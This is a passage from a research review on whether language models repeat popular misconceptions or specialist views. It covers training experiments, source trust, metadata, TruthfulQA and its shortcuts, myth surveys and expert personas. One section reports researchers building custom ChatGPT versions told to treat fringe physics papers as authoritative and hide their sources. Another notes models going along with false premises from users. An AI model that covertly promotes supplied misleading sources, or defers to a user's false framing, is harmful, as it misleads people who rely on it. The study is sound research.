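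Invented biographies differ from specialist claims in two ways. A scientific conclusion is less arbitrary than a random birth date, so a model may need fewer passages to learn it. Also, nothing in the training text contradicts the biographies. Gu and colleagues add that real collections mix easy and difficult material, which may hide the jump, though they expect each fact to have its own threshold. Such mixing may explain why Christoph and colleagues, who pooled many different facts, found a gradual curve.

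### Copies, paraphrases and rote learning

A claim's influence on a model depends on whether its wording varies, as well as on how often it is repeated. In one experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of invented chatbots. One description said that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. They then asked the model to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning German. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model behaved as described at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before any fine-tuning. After training on 300 paraphrases of each description, it did so 17% of the time.

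If the result holds in ordinary training, paraphrases that survive deduplication, such as bloggers' retellings of the left-brain story, also teach a model more than the same number of identical copies would.

Verbatim repetition still has some value. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a model with 1.5 billion parameters memorise 100 invented facts about authors, each written as two names joined by a meaningless symbol instead of words. They then fine-tuned it briefly on half of the facts in one ordinary wording and tested it with new wordings. With three passes through the original facts before fine-tuning, the model answered 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% with six passes and 98% with twenty. A model can therefore store a claim but be unable to use it to answer ordinary questions until it gets a little more training.

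### Whether a model learns to rely on a source

Here, a model "trusts" a source if training on that source's claims changes its later answers more than training on equally frequent claims from another source. This is different from preferring one of several documents in a prompt.

In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 learns which source to trust. They invented 60 chatbots and had two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, give conflicting accounts of what each one did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions, each agreeing with one of the two accounts. The researchers varied how often these descriptions agreed with TechNews, then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had only the two conflicting reports.

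When the unattributed descriptions had always agreed with TechNews, the model gave the TechNews account of the remaining chatbots 98% of the time. It did so 100% of the time when the descriptions had agreed with TechNews in 90% of cases, and 92% of the time when they had agreed in 75%. When the descriptions had agreed equally often with each outlet, the model gave the TechNews account 60% of the time, not far from an even split given the variation between runs. The model had evidently learned which outlet to follow and applied this to new subjects.

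The test measured only whether the model could recall a description. When the researchers tried to combine recall with behaving like the chatbot, their early results were inconclusive. The outlet's name was also an unusually clear clue because it appeared at the start of every report.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, separated learning about a source from learning its later claims. They replaced famous people's names with random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages. In the first stage, definitions linked each alias to a person, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and separate questions and answers gave facts about the person behind the alias. Each definition began with one of two meaningless strings of letters, called tags. Definitions with the first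 tag were always right, so the answers about "xyz" were about a queen, while definitions with the second tag were always wrong.

The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some under each tag, with no questions or answers to confirm or contradict them. The researchers then asked the model about the people behind the new aliases. It answered better when the definition had carried the first tag, so its earlier training had changed how much it learned from each source. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and was larger in bigger ones.

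In a further test, the tags correctly indicated accuracy only 95% of the time. The model relied more on the tag than on the evidence about the particular alias, so false definitions under the reliable tag influenced its answers more than true definitions under the unreliable one. This suggests that if journal papers agree with other text on thousands of uncontroversial subjects, a model might follow them on the left-brain question too, even though most of the text on that question disagrees. But the contrary evidence in the experiment was a few questions about each alias, whereas thousands of passages may support a popular belief.

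When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on new definitions under a third tag it had never seen than on those under the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, but the model may have mostly learned to discount the unreliable source rather than to trust the reliable one. When they combined the two stages into one, however, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. They stress that they used only toy datasets, and they warn that a model could treat common misunderstandings as reliable because they seem to agree with other text.

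### Formal against casual text

Real documents rarely carry such neat tags, but their style also gives clues to their source. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether existing models had already learned to favour some styles. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of details, covering birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. They wrote the two sets in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a social media post. Each version appeared in five wordings, so the two were equally frequent.

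The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on these biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the two versions. The preference score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gave the higher probability to the version from the first style, so 50% means no preference.

| Styles compared | All details | Birth dates | Average of the other four details |
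|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 56.5% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 59.9% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 49.5% |

The model favoured newspapers and scientific reports over social media and novels, but had almost no preference between the first two. It had therefore learned to distinguish formal text from casual text, which is much less useful than distinguishing specialists from journalists. This preference would reduce the influence of a casual post about being right-brained, but a newspaper feature making the same claim would count about as much as a brain-imaging paper. It would not reduce the influence of journal papers that endorse learning styles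 relative to those that reject them, because both are equally formal.

Birth dates account for much of the preference. On the other four details, scientific reports beat social media only 55% of the time. The scores also don't measure how much extra weight formal text gets, because they record only which version had the higher probability, not the size of the gap. They therefore can't show whether a formal style would give text anything close to the ninefold weight that journal papers needed in the invented corpus to change the default answer.

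The preference doesn't seem to come from a match in style between the training text and the test statements. When Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the newspapers' version still beat the novels' version 64.8% of the time. A model that only inferred the kind of writer from the prompt should have moved towards the novels' version. A single sentence may have been too weak a clue, but the result favours the hypothesis that models learn a more general reliance on some sources. Other models had similar preferences, including two Chinese ones tested in Chinese. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with size.

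Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour text with features that tend to accompany agreement with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers and added biographies in a neutral style that supported one group's version or the other's. When both groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference between them on new people. As the support became more lopsided, the model increasingly favoured the better-supported group. It could do this even when the only clue was whether an issue number was above or below 1,000.

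They then tried to change the preference for newspapers over novels. When the neutral biographies supported each style equally, the preference disappeared. When they supported novels over newspapers by 9 to 1, the model came to favour the novels' claims about new people. The preference therefore depends on agreement with other text, and modest fine-tuning can reverse it.

Whether this helps specialists when most other writers disagree with them depends on how finely a model sorts its sources. If it groups all academic writing together, agreement on other subjects may help the specialists on the disputed one. If it treats academic writing about the brain separately, it could learn to give the specialists less weight. Li and colleagues did not test this. They also studied preferences only through fine-tuning, so they could not show how the preferences arose in the original training.

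### Putting the source in front of the text

Developers usually discard a page's web address before training, which leaves a model to infer the source from the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's address before each document for the first 90% of training, and trained the model to predict the document but not the address. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them.

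A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained in this way averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for one trained on the same text without addresses. Ordinary training needed 50% more text to reach the same average. One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, which uses questions that some people answer with a common misconception. The model trained with addresses scored 38.5% on it, compared with 35.2% for the one trained on the same text without them and 37.8% for the one trained on 50% more text. The 3.3-point gain from adding addresses is promising, but the researchers trained each model only once and used at most 1,000 questions per test, so part of it may be chance.

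Adding an address to the question changed the answers too. On a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. The addresses didn't have to mean anything during training. Gao and colleagues replaced them with arbitrary codes and concluded that they mainly served to group documents from the same source. A model trained with addresses might therefore answer the left-brain question differently when given a journal's address than when given a quiz site's. But none of these tests set conflicting claims against each other, so they don't show which answer the model would give without an address.

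Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) found weaker benefits in a follow-up, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and compared several kinds of label. Web addresses raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt included five solved examples, but made a negligible difference when it included none (46.9% and 46.7%). They could not reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' two-phase method, possibly because they used a different corpus, model and testing software.

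Labelling each page with a score for its educational quality gave no clear benefit, and the averages were slightly lower than without labels. The labels should have helped if models only needed to know which text was good. But a filter had already selected the pages in FineWeb-Edu for educational quality, so they may have differed too little for the scores to be useful.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers a reason why short prompts don't benefit. Its experiments used text generated from artificial grammars, whose hidden structure the researchers knew exactly. Training with labels improved results on long prompts but not on short ones, because the models became worse at inferring the kind of text from a few words. The likely reason is that a model given a label has less need to learn subtler clues. This is a serious drawback for chatbot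 users, whose questions are mostly short and unlabelled. To improve default answers, a developer might have to add a label to every question, which would mean choosing the source for the user.

### Scattered and coherent errors

A model might also favour the truth because true statements fit together. Krestnikov tested this with mathematics, where the right answer is not in doubt. The training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, algebra and calculus, each with one correct and one incorrect worked solution. Both solutions appeared equally often and in the same format, so the model could not use frequency or style to favour the correct one. In one version of the corpus, the errors were random. In another, they were coherent, meaning that all the errors for a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

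To measure preference, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(false)]

where the sum runs over all the wrong solutions. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

| Model size (parameters) | Share for the correct solution against random errors | Share against a coherent false rule |
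|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest of these models gave the correct solution a modest advantage over random errors and none over the coherent rule. The figures slightly below 50% don't show that falsehood itself makes a solution more probable, because the false solutions were a little shorter on average and shorter texts tend to get higher probabilities. Among solutions of equal length, the four coherent figures were between 46.7% and 49.3%. The smallest models scored very low against random errors partly because they were poor at the task and gave a good deal of probability to solutions that never appeared in training.

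Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, had similar results on new problems, scoring 54.5–56.8% against random errors and 49.3–50.7% against a coherent false rule. Correct solutions kept their advantage over random errors even when they were in the minority. With four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one made up 20% of the solutions but got 36.1% of the probability in the 86-million-parameter model. However, when 60% of the solutions followed a coherent false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, in 90%.

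The current version of this single-author preprint withdraws Krestnikov's earlier argument that models favour the truth because it takes less information to describe. The argument relied on comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. The correct solution won 47% of these comparisons when there was one false rule, and 79% when there were two, applied at random. The rate rose because the second rule split the probability among more wrong solutions, so the correct one could beat each of them without becoming more likely, and not because two rules take more information to describe. The combined share stayed at about 48% in both cases. The figures in the table don't have this flaw, but the explanation in the title, that truth wins because it compresses well, no longer has direct support.

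A later experiment points to predictability instead. Krestnikov used the same list of possible wrong solutions and changed only the method of choosing among them. When the choice was random, the correct solution's share was above 50%. When it depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern the models could learn, the share fell to about 43–45%. This could mean that the models had moved towards the false system, or only that they had become less confident of the correct solution. The saved results aren't enough to tell which.

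### Popular misconceptions as coherent errors

The left-brain story resembles the false rule in many ways. Anyone who knows the story can predict what a believer will say about an accountant or a painter. Its parts also support each other, since the personality types explain the quiz results, which explain the career advice. If Krestnikov's result carries over, training would give the specialists no advantage for being right, and the model would copy the more frequent account. Another of his experiments provides some evidence that the result might carry over to ordinary prose. He replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text gave the true paragraph the higher probability in only 45.9–48.7% of comparisons.

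The analogy could fail for several reasons, some of which favour the specialists. The mathematical corpora contained no text explaining why the false rule was wrong, whereas the web has many pages that debunk the left-brain story, and a model can learn from them that writers call it a myth. A real misconception also appears alongside true statements that don't fit it. A model that has learned how brain scans work and what happens after a stroke may have some basis for doubting that one half of the brain dominates. In one exception among Krestnikov's results, the correct solution's share rose to 55.6% when a single false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution and left the rest correct. He has no explanation for this, so it only hints that errors surrounded by correct work may do worse.

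Popular accounts are also less consistent than a mathematical rule. Most believers agree that the right half of the brain is creative, but they may disagree about which half handles music or mathematics. A model could therefore repeat the general story confidently but give inconsistent answers about its details.

Other differences favour the misconception. The correct solution to an equation is as definite as the wrong one, but specialists often qualify their answers, and in different ways. Suppose 45 of 100 writers say that creative people are right-brained, while the other 55 reject this in five equally common ways that begin with different words. For example, one says that creativity uses both halves of the brain, and another that the question confuses two kinds of dominance. Each rejection then makes up 11% of the text. Asked an open question, a model run at low temperature would say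 that creative people are right-brained, although most of the writers reject this. If it were asked whether creative people are right-brained, yes or no, the rejections would add up to 55% and the model would answer no.

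## Tests of finished models where popular and specialist accounts differ

If training makes models copy what people often write, they should repeat popular misconceptions, and larger models should do so more often because they fit their training text more closely. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this in *TruthfulQA* with 817 questions that they expected some people to answer wrongly, on subjects including health, law, finance and politics. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Lin and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood, a false answer that a model gives because people often write it.

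### When larger models did worse

The researchers tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them first. They tested four families of models at a temperature of zero and judged the answers by hand. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was truthful. They recorded separately whether an answer was informative.

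The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The human scores, 94% and 87%, come from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access, so they show that the answers could be found, not that the public knows them. The models' scores don't measure how often they repeated misconceptions in general, because more than half of the questions were selected through a search for GPT-3's mistakes.

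Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family. In GPT-Neo/J, an open family trained on the Pile, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. This was partly because small models often gave answers with little content. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not give such empty answers.

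Another possible explanation is that the questions' odd form confused larger models. Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models then did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Larger models also did worse on the original questions in the GPT-Neo/J family, which the researchers had not used to select questions. These checks suggest that the models failed because of the questions' content, but none involved counting the false answers in the training text.

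Some of the false answers may also have occurred because the model misidentified the kind of text it was continuing. A question about broken mirrors or vampires often introduces folklore or fiction, where the expected answer about a broken mirror is seven years of bad luck. In that case, the model was copying the writers it predicted for that context, even if most people who write about mirrors don't believe in the curse.

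### What a high score means now

By 2025 the trend had reversed. In *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, the team behind the test reported that the most capable models often had the highest scores, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new two-choice version. Scores seemed to rise with size even among base models, though the team was unsure whether this also held when models wrote their own answers. Base models still scored substantially lower than assistants that did about as well on general exams, which suggests that post-training removes many imitative falsehoods.

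The improvement among base models is harder to explain. Larger models can learn rarer material, so they may have learned corrections that GPT-3 missed. Developers also filter web text differently now. Or the models may have learned the test itself, which has been public since 2021. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice tests, found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online. This makes a high score weaker evidence about how models handle misconceptions in general, though it doesn't show that any particular model trained on the questions.

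Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to judge written answers in place of people, and *HalluLens* (2025) notes that this judge is now deprecated. Many developers use the multiple-choice version instead, but *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on it without seeing the questions. Several wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out was likely to be right.

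The two-choice version removes this shortcut. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which the team took as a sign that the models had not been exploiting the paraphrases. This is weak evidence, because random guessing scores 50% with two choices and at most 20% with five or more.

The new version also has a shortcut. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and how many negative and hedging words they contained. It picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy without seeing the questions. The number of negative words mattered most, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without it. The researchers also cite a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answers alone. To reduce the problem, they released a subset of 476 of the 790 question pairs, in which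 the six features barely predict the correct answer.

Namjoo and colleagues point out that the right answer is often negative because the questions are about misconceptions. A model could therefore do well by learning that the correct reply to a question about a folk belief is usually "nothing happens". It would have learned how people write debunking articles, but not necessarily what specialists have found about knuckles or mirrors, and it would wrongly reject popular beliefs that are true.

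Even without these faults, TruthfulQA would measure little specialist knowledge. Lin and colleagues chose questions that don't require it and cited sources such as Wikipedia pages for the answers. The correct account is therefore usually in popular text too. They warn that a high score doesn't imply that a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

### Two studies of myths with opposite results

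Koopman and Zuccon asked four models about the 50 psychological myths and found that the models endorsed far fewer than people did. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026) report in *When Machines Get It Wrong* that models endorsed more myths about autism than people did.

| | Psychological myths | Autism |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 50, all false | 28, of which 18 are false and 10 true (2 of the true ones are repeats) |
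| Human sample | 150 psychology students | 178 people in Spain, nearly 90% with a university education |
| Human rate reported | 63% and 51% | 36.2% |
| Models' rates reported | GPT-4o 24%, Llama 3.3 70B 22%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 8%, Llama 4 17B 8% | Gemini 48.7%, Claude 44.1%, GPT-4 41.6% |
| Form of the models' answers | True or false, then an explanation | Degree of agreement, as a percentage |

A different human sample can't reverse the result for psychological myths. An earlier survey of 829 people, which Koopman and Zuccon also cite, put belief in the same myths at 43%, still far above the models' rates. The autism result depends more on the sample. The researchers recruited participants through social media, universities and personal contacts, and about a fifth had a close relationship with an autistic person. A less informed group might have done worse than the models. But the choice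 of participants can't explain why the models' own rates are much higher in the autism study than in the psychology study.

The figures in the autism study may not measure belief in myths. The paper lists the share of participants who agreed with each of the 18 false statements, and these shares average about 22%, well below the reported 36.2%. Including wrong answers to the true statements raises the average only to about 24%. Average agreement with all 26 different statements, true and false, is 37%, which is much closer to the reported figure.

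If the reported "error rate" is the average rate of agreement, a higher number doesn't necessarily mean more errors. Someone who answered everything correctly would score 31%. A model that accepted all the true statements and a fifth of the myths would score about 45%, roughly the models' average, even though it accepted slightly fewer myths than the participants did. This is only one possible explanation of the discrepancy. The models' results on individual statements would show whether it is right, but the paper doesn't report them.

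The scoring also differed between people and models. Participants used a five-point scale, and only "agree" or "strongly agree" counted as belief, so a middle answer added nothing to their total. The researchers recorded the models' answers as percentages of agreement. A 40% rating for a false statement, which meant the statement was more wrong than right, would still have added 40% to the total.

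Many of the statements are also hard to judge without context. Several refer to autistic people only as "they", as in "They do not adapt to changes". The participants knew that the questionnaire was about autism, but the paper doesn't report what context the models got. The statements also don't specify whether they apply to all autistic people or only to many. Difficulty with change is common in autism, so a model that partly agrees may be describing a tendency, while the answer key treats the statement as a claim about everyone.

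The psychology study has the opposite weakness, because every statement on its list is supposed to be false. A model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. The instruction to answer "true" or "false" also makes the text look like a quiz about myths, in which surprising claims about the mind are usually wrong. Adding true statements that sound like myths would show whether the models can tell them from actual myths.

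Specialists probably also disagree more about some of the items than about others. The list comes from a 2009 book and includes the claims that people use only 10% of their brains and that psychiatric labels stigmatise people and cause harm. A model that agrees with the second claim may be following a specialist who disagrees with the book.

Much of the difference could also arise because popular writers have debunked some myths more widely than others. Many of the psychological myths are famous as myths, so most of the text about them may reject them. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel report a similar pattern within their study, where the models did better than people on well-known falsehoods, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, but worse on statements about empathy, school and repetitive behaviour.

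Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel attribute this to experience. Someone who knows an autistic person can see that the person has empathy, while a model has only text, much of which describes autism as a set of deficits. This is plausible, but if it were the main reason, participants who knew an autistic person should have done much better than the rest, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. A simpler possibility is that text about empathy in autism is more divided than text about screens. Specialist text may be divided too, since the idea that autistic people lack empathy grew partly out of early research on how they understand other people's minds. Adding older journal papers to a corpus could therefore reinforce the myth.

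Koopman and Zuccon also suggest that the models they tested may have been trained on more text refuting the myths than supporting them. They mention other possibilities, including careful selection of training text, safety measures and an ability that emerges in large models for some other reason. Neither study counted the text about any of its myths, so neither can test these explanations. If debunking is the explanation, models should do worst on myths that specialists reject but popular writers seldom discuss.

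### Fringe physics and unwritten judgments

Most well-known myths have a published refutation that a model can learn from. But specialists don't write down everything they think, and they often ignore a bad paper instead of answering it. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, studied this problem using gravitational waves, the ripples in spacetime that the LIGO observatory detects with lasers, and the fine-structure constant. This constant is a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetism. Physicists can measure it but don't know why it has that value.

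The researchers set up two custom versions of ChatGPT, one for each area, without retraining the underlying model, GPT-5.1. They gave each version ten papers from viXra, a website for papers with alternative views, and told it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to reveal where they came from. Two physicists then scored answers from the custom versions and from ordinary GPT-5.1 out of ten.

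The ordinary model scored between 6 and 10 on each of 11 questions, averaging about 7.9, while the custom versions scored between 0 and 2. One question was whether gravitational waves exist. Both answers were yes, but the ordinary model's answer described ripples in spacetime that experiments have confirmed, while the custom version's described oscillations of the gravitational field or the quantum vacuum, contrary to the mainstream theory.

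Collins and colleagues call this manipulation "malignment", the use of alignment methods to promote misleading views. They spent about ten hours choosing the papers for each area and a few more hours writing the instructions. The low marks are unsurprising because the models were told to follow the fringe papers. They show how a supplied source can change an answer rather than what a model learned in training, and the ordinary model's marks are better evidence of the latter. Collins and colleagues expect such models to give mainstream answers on technical subjects most of the time because mainstream science dominates online material about those subjects. This agrees with the theoretical prediction that models should do well on specialist questions that the public ignores.

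The two physicists sometimes gave different marks. The expert answer to whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant was "we don't know yet". GPT-5.1 also wrote that nobody has explained it, but added that it can probably be derived from a deeper theory. One physicist gave this answer 10 and the other gave it 6. Two specialists may disagree about whether a model has reproduced the expert view when the answer depends on how confident to be.

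Collins and Thorne (2026) argue more broadly in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that physicists learn which papers to ignore through years of conversation with colleagues. They base this on a 2014 study in which scientists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper on gravitational waves. The scientists relied largely on tacit knowledge, which they had never written down and had built up mostly by talking within closed groups of experts.

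Collins gives an example in a post on an LSE blog. In 1996 Joe Weber, the founder of gravitational-wave physics, published a finding that would have deserved a Nobel Prize if it had been true. Collins asked physicists in the field about the paper and could not find one who had read it, because Weber had lost so much credibility with them.

If nobody answers such a paper, a corpus may contain the claim but not the experts' verdict on it. This probably matters little when there is plenty of mainstream text on the subject, since one paper adds almost nothing to the total. It matters more when fringe writers publish a lot and specialists don't respond. The supposed link between the fine-structure constant and the golden ratio looks like such a case, because few physicists have a reason to write a paper denying it. Yet ordinary GPT-5.1 called the resemblance a coincidence, and the physicists gave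 its answer scores of 8 and 9. A model can therefore sometimes give the specialists' verdict on a claim that they have probably seldom discussed in print. GPT-5.1 may have learned this from general physics, from text about numerology or from post-training that encourages caution.

Models did worse on two questions that called for more specialised understanding. When the researchers asked several models whether detectors like LIGO could detect a symmetrical "breathing" gravitational wave, the answers mostly just described how the detectors work. Some said such a wave would be undetectable, and some proposed methods that no one familiar with the experiment would suggest. The researchers' example is a failure to understand that a large detector can't be turned to face another direction.

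They also asked models to write a paper about LIGO's supposed detection of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two noticed that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO to detect. But the prompt presented the detection as real, so the models may have been going along with the user, as models did with the practical questions in the study of brain myths by Richter and colleagues. Both limits are also established physics, so these failures are weak evidence about knowledge that exists only in conversation.

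Four members of the group have since extended the argument in a paper that lists 13 weaknesses of language models, as Shipton describes in *AI makes mistakes because of its lack of human knowledge, says report*. One is a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not there is a reliable basis. No independent team seems to have repeated the physics tests with later models.

### Published conclusions and experts' confidence

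Models can also follow specialist text too closely. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) studied how people and models interpret research conclusions about a whole category that don't say how many of its members they apply to, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Scientists often write this way even when they have studied only a small, unrepresentative group.

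The researchers showed 18 conclusions from leading psychology and medicine journals to 192 laypeople, who had at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. They also collected 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The people and the models rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was on five-point scales. The table shows each group's average difference from laypeople for conclusions worded like the one about statins, after adjusting for other differences.

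| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the conclusions as less trustworthy than laypeople did, while both models rated them as more trustworthy than laypeople did. If the models had copied popular opinion, their ratings should have been close to the laypeople's. One explanation is that they learned from the many papers that state conclusions in this confident form. A paper's last line seldom includes the doubts a specialist reader would have, so a model could reproduce what specialists write but not how much they believe it.

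The effect of wording supports this. When Peters and colleagues put a conclusion in the past tense, which suggests that it describes only the people in the study, ratings of how widely it applied fell more among psychologists and biomedical researchers than among laypeople. The models' ratings fell less, if at all. The experts evidently treated the tense as a sign of the study's limits, something the models largely did not do.

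The models could instead have learned to sound this confident from news reports and popular science, which also state findings in this form. Post-training may have contributed too. When the researchers asked for the best way to report a significant result, ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified form 52% of the time, compared with 6% of people, and often explained that this was clearer for non-experts. DeepSeek mostly preferred "this study suggests", as people did. If the training text alone determined this preference, the two models would probably have been more alike, because both had learned from large collections of similar papers.

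There are also no correct answers to compare the ratings with. Many studies support the claim about statins, and a model that has learned about those studies may be right to find the claim more credible than a psychologist does. The 18 conclusions come from leading journals, so a reader who trusts all of them will rarely be badly wrong. To show that a model is overconfident, researchers would need to include conclusions that later studies failed to confirm.

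Asking a model to name papers on a subject from memory could test more directly whether frequency also matters within specialist literature. A model that follows frequency should mostly name the most cited papers. On learning styles, these might well include papers that assume the theory is true. A specialist would give more weight to a careful critique, even one that few papers cite.

### Several possible causes for the same answer

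Public opinion is an easier subject for this kind of test, because surveys show what each group thinks. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. The early base model they tested matched liberals and conservatives about equally well, but in general the models differed from the groups about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. The groups the models matched worst included people aged 65 or over and widowed people. Perhaps these groups write less of the text on the web, but the survey answers alone can't confirm this.

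A model can also learn more about a group's opinions than its answers show. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang estimated the opinions of 22 demographic groups from models' internal calculations. These estimates matched the groups' real answers 52–66% better than the models' answers did. A poor match in a model's answers therefore doesn't prove that the group was missing from its training text.

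Tests on myths have the same problem. Suppose an assistant endorses 8% of the statements on a list of myths. Its corpus may mostly reject them, in which case the model has copied the majority. Or most of the corpus may endorse them, and people who rated the model's answers during post-training taught it to reject them. It may also have learned the published list and its answers, or learned to answer "false" whenever a statement sounds like a myth. The score is the same in each case, but the model's answers about a myth that is not on any list would differ.

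GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash endorse psychological myths at low rates. This could be because the specialists' account was more common in the training text, because the models gave it more weight, or because post-training corrected them. Testing each model before and after post-training would help to separate these explanations, as would counting the training passages that endorse or reject each myth. Outsiders can't do either, because the companies haven't released the base models or the training text.

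## Experiments with prompts: asking for the expert's view and supplying sources

A model may have learned the experts' view but not give it by default, and asking for that view can reveal this. If the model repeats the left-brain story in reply to a casual question but gives the neuroscientists' view on request, training must already have taught it that view, or enough to work it out. This seems to have happened when Richter and colleagues asked models to correct unsupported assumptions, which led them to catch more myths about the brain. A failed request is harder to interpret, because either the model never learned the experts' view or the prompt didn't bring it out.

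An answer can also sound more expert without making a different claim. "Creative cognition shows right-hemispheric dominance in artistically inclined individuals" restates the popular idea that artistic people are "right-brained" in the vocabulary of a journal paper. To find out whose view a prompt brings out, researchers have to score the claim separately from the wording.

### Instructions to answer as an expert

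In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six models with personas, which are descriptions of someone the model should act as. Eight of the twelve personas described experts in broad areas such as maths, coding and the humanities. On the MMLU exam, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest version of the expert personas and 66.3% with the longest.

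The results were more mixed on MT-Bench, a test of written answers that another model marks out of ten. Expert personas raised the scores in five of eight categories, including science and technology (by 0.60 points), but lowered them in coding, maths and the humanities. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to the persona leading the model to structure its answers in a way that the marking model scored higher, without adding any facts. In one of their examples, a small model correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when told to be a maths expert.

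They conjecture that a persona makes a model focus on following instructions rather than recalling facts. They also tested models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. Every persona improved these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, whatever its field. A matching expert persona helped little or no more than a random one, so expertise can't explain the improvement.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks and got more favourable results. Most of their expert personas were a single sentence, such as "You are an expert in biology". Depending on the model and the type of expert, the personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78–100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did particularly well as an expert in a fairly specific field, improving significantly on 37% of the tasks and getting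 worse on none. Gemma-2-27B, acting as an expert in a very narrow field, got worse on 22% of the tasks and improved on 11%.

Irrelevant details sometimes had a larger effect. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. This figure comes from the worst of several irrelevant personas, so it exaggerates the typical effect, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a drop on tasks with hundreds of questions. Comparing one expert prompt with no persona may therefore partly measure how sensitive the model is to any extra sentence.

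The two studies used different models, exams and personas, so they don't directly contradict each other. Hu and colleagues also cite an earlier test of 162 roles that found no reliable benefit. Telling a model that it is an expert seems to be a weak and unreliable way to make it more accurate.

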